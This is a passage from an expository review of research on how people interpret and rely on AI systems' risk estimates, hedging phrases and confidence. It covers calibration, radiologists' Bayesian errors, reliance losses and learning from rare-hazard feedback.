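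They then tested the formula on new participants, 50 per task. In the United States, the overstated confidence improved accuracy in nearly all tasks. In Britain, where they used two tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities and 5.2 overall.

The exaggeration probably helped because the advice was more accurate than people's own judgement. In the earlier data, people working alone were right about 64% of the time on paintings and 71% on cities, while the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time. Anything that moved people towards the advice would probably have helped. If the advice were worse than their own judgement, the same exaggeration would do harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and advise against using it in practice.

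The experiment counted correct answers, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The formula never moves an estimate across 50%, but it can easily move one across a lower threshold. With α = 1 and β = 1, a 20% risk of a hazard is displayed as 8.4%. The system's answer would still be that there is probably no hazard, but the team would now go in unprotected and lose 10 units on average instead of 5.

### Estimates that fit a person's own confidence

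People usually have some impression of a risk before they see the AI's estimate. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who takes precautions at one level of risk would also take them if both the AI's estimate and the person's own were higher. They prove that deciding this way can prevent the person from making the best decisions, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

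Suppose the team visits 1,000 sites and forms its own impression of each before the system states a risk of 9% or 20%. The table gives the number of sites with the hazard.

| Team's impression | System states 9% | System states 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Looks safe | 1 of 400 | 96 of 300 |
| Looks dangerous | 44 of 100 | 4 of 200 |

The system is perfectly calibrated: 45 of the 500 sites it rates at 9% contain the hazard, as do 100 of the 500 it rates at 20%. The team's impressions are also informative, since 16% of the sites that look dangerous to them contain the hazard, compared with 14% of those that look safe. But the risk is only 2% at sites that look dangerous to the team and that the system rates at 20%. Perhaps the smell of a harmless cleaning fluid makes these sites look dangerous and also raises the system's estimate.

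The best policy is to go in unprotected when both signs are good or both are bad. No sensible team would discover this without records, because it means going without protection when the second sign is also bad. If the team treats a higher number as a greater danger, its best policy is to use protection unless both signs are good. The total loss over the 1,000 visits is then 800 units higher, because protection uses 5 units at each of 200 sites where the average loss without it is only 1.

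Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the estimates aligned if the true risk never falls when the AI's estimate rises, the person's own confidence rises, or both do. To measure how badly a system fails this condition, they take the largest drop:

maximum alignment error = max [P(hazard | a, h) − P(hazard | a′, h′)], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

Here a and a′ are possible AI estimates, and h and h′ are levels of the person's confidence that the hazard is present. In the example, the largest drop is from 44% to 2%, an error of 0.42. If the error is 0, some policy that treats higher numbers as greater danger is the best possible. The paper shows that a developer can reduce the error by calibrating the estimates separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would display 44% instead of 9% when the team thought a site looked dangerous.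 It would need the team's impression before displaying the estimate.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and said how likely a card drawn from the pile was to be red. The player guessed the colour, saw the AI's probability of red and could then change the guess. Each point won was worth 12 pence.

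Each probability the AI gave applied to two piles, one with more red cards than stated and one with fewer, so the AI was calibrated on average. In the misaligned group, players saw too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. For the same AI estimate, they therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. A second group saw unbiased samples, and a third saw samples with the opposite bias. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the misaligned group, 0.06 in the unbiased group and 0.10 in the group with the opposite bias.

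Players whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to that colour in the two better-aligned groups than in the misaligned group. However, in some rounds the AI led players in the better-aligned groups away from a good first guess. Calibration does not explain the difference between the groups, since the misaligned group had the lowest measured calibration error.

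Misalignment may explain only part of the gap in results between the groups. The biased samples in the misaligned group made the players' impressions resemble the AI's estimates, so the AI had fewer chances to correct a wrong guess. The theory sets a limit on how well a player can do while treating higher numbers as stronger evidence, but that limit hardly differed between the groups, so most of the gap must have come from how players used the information.

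A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison. It saw samples with the same bias as the misaligned group, but its AI estimates were adjusted to fit players' confidence. The researchers calculated the adjustment from games that 302 other people had played. It cut the maximum alignment error to 0.12. Players made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often than the misaligned group, whether or not their first guess had been right, but the evidence for this improvement was strong only when the first guess had been right. Fitting an AI's estimates to people's confidence can therefore help, but the benefit in this game was small.

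### Words instead of numbers

Many people find phrases such as "probably" more natural than percentages, but different readers can take the same phrase to mean different things. If one team member reads "unlikely" as 5% and another reads it as 20%, they may disagree about whether to protect against a risk even though they agree on the costs. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that research has found five phrases that people read consistently enough to form a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". It also reports earlier findings that language models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do, but that the models' prior beliefs about the statement distort the result.

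Developers can use data on how people read hedging phrases to choose wording that conveys a model's estimate more accurately, though better wording doesn't improve the estimate itself. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to match hedging phrases to a model's confidence. Fixed lists omit much of what models write, so *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) adds a larger collection of hedged statements that people have rated for confidence.

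*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers act on hedges. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI system, which were based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot and included links to sources. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). All participants could search the internet.

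| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with an AI that never hedged. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people with the unhedged AI gave correct answers 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. One reason is that 93% of people without the AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those with the unhedged AI. First-person hedges made people more likely to search on the questions where the hedges appeared.

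The two kinds of hedge seem to have worked differently. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere answered 44% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for people who had seen impersonal hedges and for those who never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges also said they were less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges had more effect on the particular answers that contained them, raising accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong but lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. The analysis was exploratory, so this difference needs a proper test.

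The experiment probably overstates the benefit of hedging in general. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The AI was also wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to look elsewhere. With a more accurate system, random hedges would more often lead people to reject correct answers. Hedges that marked the doubtful answers could do better than either kind tested here.

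A language model often has a useful internal measure of its uncertainty that readers don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model gave to its answer with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The study used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o. Readers saw only the answer and the model's usual explanation, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

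The readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but length carried no information about accuracy in these tests and did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

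The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases where the two agreed. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

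A decision about a hazard is different, because someone who learns that "no hazard" is a doubtful answer can take precautions without knowing the correct answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could also look for better information. The value of an honest hedge therefore depends largely on what the reader can do in response.

Showing uncertainty in more detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty signals for single words or word fragments, for the relations an answer describes, and for the whole answer. Signals on single words made people agree with the AI more often. Signals on relations did not, but they made people less likely to click on links or search the web. These people seem to have treated the signals as a substitute for checking the answer.

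## How people combine an AI estimate with their own judgement

Someone who reads an AI system's estimate correctly still has to combine it with what they already know. A radiologist may have studied the X-ray before the estimate appears, and a member of a site team may have smelled gas. How much the estimate should change their minds depends on how strong the AI's evidence is and how much of it they have already taken into account.

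### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It multiplies the odds of the hazard by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs when the hazard is present than when it is absent. On the log-odds scale, multiplication becomes addition:

log odds given both = log odds from one's own evidence + log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate.

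Suppose 10% of sites contain the hazard, so the odds are 1 to 9. A team member looks at a photograph of a site and notices a stain that is four times as common at hazardous sites as at harmless ones. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. An AI system has analysed the same photograph, and its reading alone would also multiply the odds by 4. If the two readings are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If the AI has only detected the same stain, its reading adds nothing and the probability is still 31%.

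Two readings are independent here if, among hazardous sites and separately among harmless ones, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Two readings of the same photograph will rarely be independent. If protection cost 20 units, the threshold would be 40%, and a team that counted the stain twice would spend 20 units to avoid an average loss of about 15.

Overlapping evidence can even reverse the direction in which an AI's estimate should move someone. Suppose the base rate is 10%, the team member's own reading puts the risk at 50%, and the AI states 20%. Compared with the base rate, the AI's figure multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who treats it as independent evidence moves up to 69%. But when a site looks this bad to a person and the hazard is present, the AI may usually state much more than 20%. In that case, the AI's 20% is evidence against the hazard, and the correct probability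 might be 35%.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from the benchmark with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds from one's own evidence.

A perfect Bayesian has b and d both equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If b is larger, they give it too much, which is automation bias. People can also make the separate error of calculating the likelihood ratio as if the AI's estimate were independent of their own evidence, which counts shared evidence twice.

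Someone who only underweights the AI's evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes their decision, a Bayesian would have changed it too, so they are never worse off for seeing the estimate. If AI help makes people less accurate in some identifiable group of cases, then underweighting alone cannot be the reason. Overweighting and double counting, however, can both leave people worse off than they would have been without the estimate.

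### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's estimates with their own judgement. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and based its probabilities only on the patient's X-ray.

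For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. All the radiologists first saw a summary of the AI's past performance and its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

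Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against an expert panel. Five chest specialists at another hospital read every X-ray along with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. An AI that detects something the panel missed therefore scores worse. The results also held under several other standards, including one that left out cases where the panel was unsure, but all of these relied on human readings too.

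The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were taking it into account. But on average their estimates did not get significantly closer to the panel's verdicts. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the verdicts by 4%, which shows that radiologists can use information the AI lacks.

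### Why the AI helped in some cases and did harm in others

On average, the gains and losses from the AI's help roughly cancel out. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, its help brought radiologists' readings closer to the panel's. When it put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists did worse than without it. Help also improved readings that the radiologists had been unsure about, and worsened those where they had been confident that the finding was absent.

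Double counting explains this pattern. An estimate near zero is strong evidence that a finding is absent, and it usually moved radiologists in the right direction. An estimate of 30% can look like a warning next to the base rate, even if it should reassure a radiologist who has already examined the image. After seeing estimates between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, whereas a Bayesian in their position would have lowered them.

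To estimate b and d, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist to read the same patient with and without the AI, and 68 radiologists did so. Thirty-three read each patient in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget their earlier readings. The other 35 read each patient first without the AI and then with it.

The researchers also had to work out how far each AI estimate should have moved the radiologist's own, although they could not observe what the radiologist had noticed in the image. As a stand-in, they used the probabilities the radiologist had given for all the findings without the AI. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from these probabilities and the AI's. The correct adjustment was the model's log odds minus the radiologist's. Someone who ignores the overlap would instead adjust by the log odds given the AI's estimate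 alone, minus the log odds of the base rate.

They then fitted the formula under three assumptions about how radiologists treat the overlap. They used other radiologists' readings of the same case to limit the effect of random errors in one person's readings.

| Assumption about the radiologists | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treat the AI's evidence as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
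| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They allow for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits significantly better than the others, so the radiologists seem to make both errors. Using its weights, someone who saw the stain in the photograph and then the AI's reading would estimate 41%. The correct estimate is 64% if the two readings are independent, so 41% is too low, and 31% if they are the same evidence, so 41% is too high.

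The two adjustments can also be compared case by case. In 22.5% of readings, the adjustment that ignores the overlap was in the wrong direction. The AI would have brought a Bayesian 8.5 percentage points closer to the panel's verdict in these cases, but the radiologists ended up 4.2 points further away. In 25% of readings, ignoring the overlap gave an adjustment in the right direction that was no larger than the correct one, and the radiologists ended up 9.5 points closer. In the rest, the adjustment was in the right direction but too large, and they ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out, which matches the lack of an average gain.

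The evidence for double counting is good, although Agarwal and colleagues did not register this test of the models in advance. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which does not fit the idea, also considered in the study, that fear of being sued makes them revise their estimates only upwards.

The weight of 0.26 is harder to interpret, because a radiologist who suspects some overlap but can't tell where it is might reasonably discount everything the AI reports. But the third version of the model, which accounts for overlap separately, still puts the weight at only 0.53, so caution about overlap is unlikely to explain all of the underweighting.

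### Assigning cases to the radiologist or the AI

Radiologists do not correctly combine the AI's estimate with their own evidence, so seeing it could make their decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the AI's estimate for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the estimate should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

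For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly working without the AI. But if radiologists were perfect Bayesians, then at a cost of $10,000 per missed finding the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and most of the others would go to a radiologist who could see its estimate.

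The AI's estimate improves radiologists' readings most when it puts the probability near zero, but in those cases the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better without seeing its estimate. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI's help.

This policy may be hard to apply in a hospital. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist checks an X-ray for many, and one doubtful finding would mean someone has to read the image anyway. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases the AI was unsure about. CheXpert dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their results in 2023, so a newer AI could change which cases fall into each of the two groups. Radiologists may also agree with an AI more or less often in daily practice than in an experiment on past patients.

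### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

The benchmark also requires people to state their own odds correctly. Suppose someone has to judge whether the person in a photograph is over 21, and half of the people shown are. They are 95% sure the answer is yes, but when they are that sure, they are right only 70% of the time. An AI with independent evidence puts the probability at 20%, which divides their odds by 4. Starting from 95%, they arrive at 83% and keep their answer, when they should have started from 70%, arrived at 37% and changed it. Underconfident people, by contrast, give up good answers too easily.

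*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) used this task with 732 online participants and 160 photographs. Some participants saw a well-calibrated AI's estimates for half the photographs, and knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The researchers measured each person's ability and calibration on photographs without AI help. They measured calibration as the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, which shows whether a person is overconfident overall but not whether they know which of their answers are doubtful.

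People with low ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most. But low-ability people were generally worse calibrated, which reduced their gains. Caplin and colleagues estimate that without miscalibration, the AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much.

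*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked for the same pattern in the data on the 227 radiologists. It used 15 findings instead of two and counted a reading as correct if the radiologist's and the panel's estimates were on the same side of 50%. By this measure, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated than others of similar accuracy improved by about 0.5 percentage points more, which is as large as the average gain. Those who were more accurate to begin with improved less.

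The calibration result is fragile. It fell just short of statistical significance when Martin gave each radiologist equal weight, and was clearly not significant when he measured calibration with the ECE. Martin also worked on the photograph study, so this is not an independent replication. The study is still useful evidence that the pattern may extend to experts.

Neither study changed anyone's confidence, so something else about well-calibrated people could explain their gains. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to change people's confidence in *Are You Really Sure?*. Online participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In a first study of 94 people, those whose confidence was less well calibrated more often gave a wrong final answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

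A second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of trying to improve calibration. One group had to give reasons why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet on their answers. The third group first answered 20 practice questions. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and after the last they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Giving reasons and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but people found giving reasons mentally demanding.

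In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half had the feedback session first. Those who had the session were better calibrated and, when they disagreed with the AI, more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. They rejected correct advice less often and were more accurate overall, but accepted wrong advice just as often as the others.

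Practice may explain some of these gains. The feedback session included 20 extra questions with the correct answers, which could have taught people to judge incomes better as well as to judge their own accuracy. Better income judgements alone would reduce measured under-reliance, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer after correct advice as under-reliance. Giving the comparison group the same questions and answers, without the feedback on confidence, would have helped to separate the two effects.

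### Following advice too often, and following the wrong advice

To separate the loss from the wrong level of reliance from the loss from following advice in the wrong cases, Guo and colleagues compare four average payoffs:

- R₀, from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it
- R, from following the AI exactly when its advice has the better expected payoff
- Rₘ, from following it as often as the real person does, but in the best cases for doing so
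- B, the payoff the person actually gets.

The most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case is R − R₀. The two losses are shares of this gain:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀), and discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀).

"Discrimination" here refers to the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, and not to how well the AI ranks cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions worth one point each. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 questions that need calculation and 30% of the 50 that need local knowledge. Always following the AI earns 55 points on average, and never following it earns 45. Following it only on the calculation questions earns 75, so choosing when to follow the AI can add 20 points over always following it.

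A real person follows the AI on 40 calculation questions and 30 local ones, which earns 57 points. Someone who followed it on the best 70 questions would earn 67. The reliance loss is therefore (75 − 67)/20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (67 − 57)/20 = 0.5. Relying on the AI less would not by itself solve the problem, because a person who followed it on 50 questions picked at random would have the right level of reliance but earn only 50 points, less than by always following it.

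In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with various kinds of AI help. In almost every condition, they did worse than if they had always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements, because the AI was so much better at the task. The experiment could therefore show little about whether people and an AI can do better together than apart.

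Participants made better decisions when they were told how accurate the AI was than when they saw a heatmap highlighting the words behind its answer. In the reanalysis, the reliance loss was similar with both kinds of help, so the difference came mainly from a smaller discrimination loss when participants knew the AI's accuracy. This is surprising because an overall accuracy figure doesn't directly show which answers are wrong.

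Discrimination losses are hard to measure exactly. When every case is a different text and researchers work out the best choices from the observed outcomes, their ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers, which makes R too high. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results and reached the same overall conclusions with a more cautious method.

The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, but the right probability can be higher or lower than both. For example, if a person and an AI independently estimate 31%, their combined evidence can justify an estimate of 64%.

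### Attempts to correct the errors

In the first study by Ma and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and they were no more accurate overall.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles, and in another, 80 answered law-school admission questions. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of the ten problems. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's correct answers and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong.

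| Display | Puzzles: accepted correct AI answer | Puzzles: recovered from AI error | Law questions: accepted correct AI answer | Law questions: recovered from AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer with probabilities for each option | 76% | 38% | 55% | 35% |
| AI answer with a language model's explanation | 84% | 16% | 89% | 48% |

On the puzzles, neither measure differed significantly between displays, and none of the additions significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. The comparison is also imperfect because different AI models supplied the answers for different displays. On the law questions, people were right 73% of the time when they saw explanations, compared with 49% when they saw only the AI's answer and 47% when they saw probabilities. Explanations were the only display that helped people do better than the AI's own 60%. They may have worked better on these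 questions because a reader can check a written argument for flaws, but people still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the answer and then stayed about the same, while confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

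None of these experiments taught people to recognise when the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. A formula could combine the person's estimate with the AI's instead. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one using the AI's probabilities and those that radiologists gave when they had the clinical history but no AI assistance. The formula had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Its performance in practice is uncertain, because radiologists who knew that a formula would adjust their estimates might exaggerate them to keep their influence on the result.

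## What people learn from an AI system's hits and misses

People who work with an AI system for long enough can compare its estimates with what happened and learn to recalibrate them in their heads, without a formula. They can learn this quickly when they see many outcomes, but serious hazards are usually too rare for that.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. After each round they learned the answer, and they earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

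The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI's confidence | AI was probably right when it stated | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | more than 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | more than 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | more than 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | less than 50% | 42% | 69% |

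People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed pattern was much harder to learn, and 44% of people in that group failed, which Li and Steyvers defined as an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with the same form as Platt scaling:

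log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence.

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the person's belief at every level of confidence, and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. Someone who takes the AI at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each round, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the probability they had given it. The difference is the prediction error, δ, and it changes both terms:

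new b = b + α × δ, and new w = w + α′ × δ × log odds of the stated confidence.

The learning rates α and α′ set the size of the changes, and each can differ between the AI's right and wrong answers.

On average, people started with trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69, so when the AI stated 90% confidence, they gave it an 89% chance of being right. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error δ is −0.89. With the learning rates fitted to the overconfident group, 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, the person gives it an 82% chance of being right.

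By the last round, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, people who learned that the AI's confidence was backwards ended with a sensitivity of about −2, so they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. The rest ended near zero. They had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not worked out that it was backwards. They also had much lower fitted learning rates for sensitivity, but this mostly describes the difference between the two kinds of people rather than explaining it.

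Participants only had to answer yes or no, so a rough cut-off was enough. Someone who learned to reject the overconfident AI's answers when its stated confidence was below about 75% didn't need to know whether a stated 60% meant a 5% or a 40% chance of being right. The experiment is weaker evidence that people can learn what a particular estimate means, as a team with a risk threshold of 10% would need to do when an AI states a risk of 6%.

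The task was also unusually easy to learn from. People got feedback immediately after every round, and the AI was wrong about 25 times in 50. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of them correctly. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people would probably find it harder to learn from delayed or missing feedback.

### Confident errors and lost trust

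An AI's reliability can change, and what people learned during a bad period may then mislead them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and its confidence in each. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

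For one group, the AI was right 70% of the time throughout and was more confident when it was right. For a second group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, starting at question 11, and then followed the same pattern as in the first group for the remaining 45 questions. A third group instead saw five right answers with low confidence.

The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group without errors. After those errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the other group. Underconfident answers reduced bets much less but lowered earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

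In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied how many confident errors the AI made. One error had no clear effect on bets. The effect stopped growing at about five errors, but earnings kept falling, to 2.9 cents per question after nine. Among people who saw nine errors, accuracy in judging the AI recovered from 72% to 84% after question 40, but they hardly raised their bets.

Participants had good reason to be cautious, since they could not know that the AI's unreliable period was over. But low bets cost them money once the AI was reliable again. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who was right 78% of the time would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

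Mistrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. This wider mistrust is reasonable only if the same fault affects both subjects. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reviews earlier experiments suggesting that people also judge an AI more harshly for errors on tasks they consider easy. This can mislead them, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for an AI.

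Pointing out an AI's miscalibration is only a partial solution. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that support designed to help people notice it lowered their trust in both overconfident and underconfident AIs. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, even though they were correct more often than its stated confidence implied.

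### Rare hazards give little feedback

Suppose the team would lose 250 units if it encountered a hazard and protection still costs 5, so the threshold for using protection is a 2% risk. The system estimates the risk at 1% for every site, but the true risk is 3%. The team therefore goes in unprotected and loses an average of 7.5 units per visit, more than the 5 it would have spent on protection.

The team may not find out for a long time. The chance of making 30 unprotected entries without harm is 0.97³⁰, or 40%. A team that does so has saved 150 units on protection and has reason to think the system is right. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of a clean run would be 74%, less than twice as high, so the run is only weak evidence for the stated figure. One encounter in 30 entries would also be weak evidence, because it is only about 1.7 times as likely at a risk of 3% as at 1%.

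The problem is worse for rarer harms. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If seizures follow 2 in 10,000 vaccinations, a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing even one seizure.

A team that refuses a task usually gets no feedback on the risk estimate. Suppose the system states 12% at sites where the true risk is 4%, and the team stays away from them. It will never see evidence that the estimate is too high. If the system instead states 4% where the risk is 12%, the team goes in and eventually suffers harm. The team therefore tends to discover underestimates, while overestimates can last indefinitely. Psychologists call a similar pattern the hot-stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove lid and then avoids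 cold ones too. To correct overestimates, the team would have to inspect some of the sites it refused. Even when it goes in, people wearing protection may not learn the outcome, for example if their sealed suits keep them from noticing whether there was gas.

### Why safe experience makes people take more risk

People tend to overweight small probabilities they read about, but they usually underweight rare events they know from experience. Hertwig and Wulff report a meta-analysis of experiments in which people either read the odds of a gamble or learned them by sampling its outcomes. When an event had a probability of 5% or less, choices that underweighted it were 13.3 percentage points more common among people who sampled outcomes than among those who read the odds.

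Seeing outcomes can change people's choices even when they already know the odds. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They were told the exact odds, and the average loss was the same for both options. Before any feedback, 49% took the gamble. After five rounds in which they saw the outcomes of both options, 65% did.

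Erev attributes this to people relying on a few past cases. If an event has probability p, the probability that it is absent from k cases is (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, this is above one half for any k up to 13, so most people who recall 13 or fewer cases will remember no loss. In other experiments, people were least likely to avoid a gamble three rounds after it produced a rare large loss, and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds afterwards, so they were not simply following the most recent outcomes. Erev suggests that they look for past situations that resemble the present one, and few of these will include a recent loss.

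An accurate AI estimate can therefore lose its influence after several safe entries, even though the risk has not changed. A team might buy too much protection when it first reads "5%" and too little a month later. Hertwig and Wulff note that a warning has more effect at the start than after people have had safe experiences, which is a reason to agree on the decision threshold before the first visit. People may also stop checking for the same reason. *Click or skip*, by Roth, Wänke and Erev, reports laboratory experiments in which people also underweighted rare events when deciding whether to check something.

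### False alarms and misses

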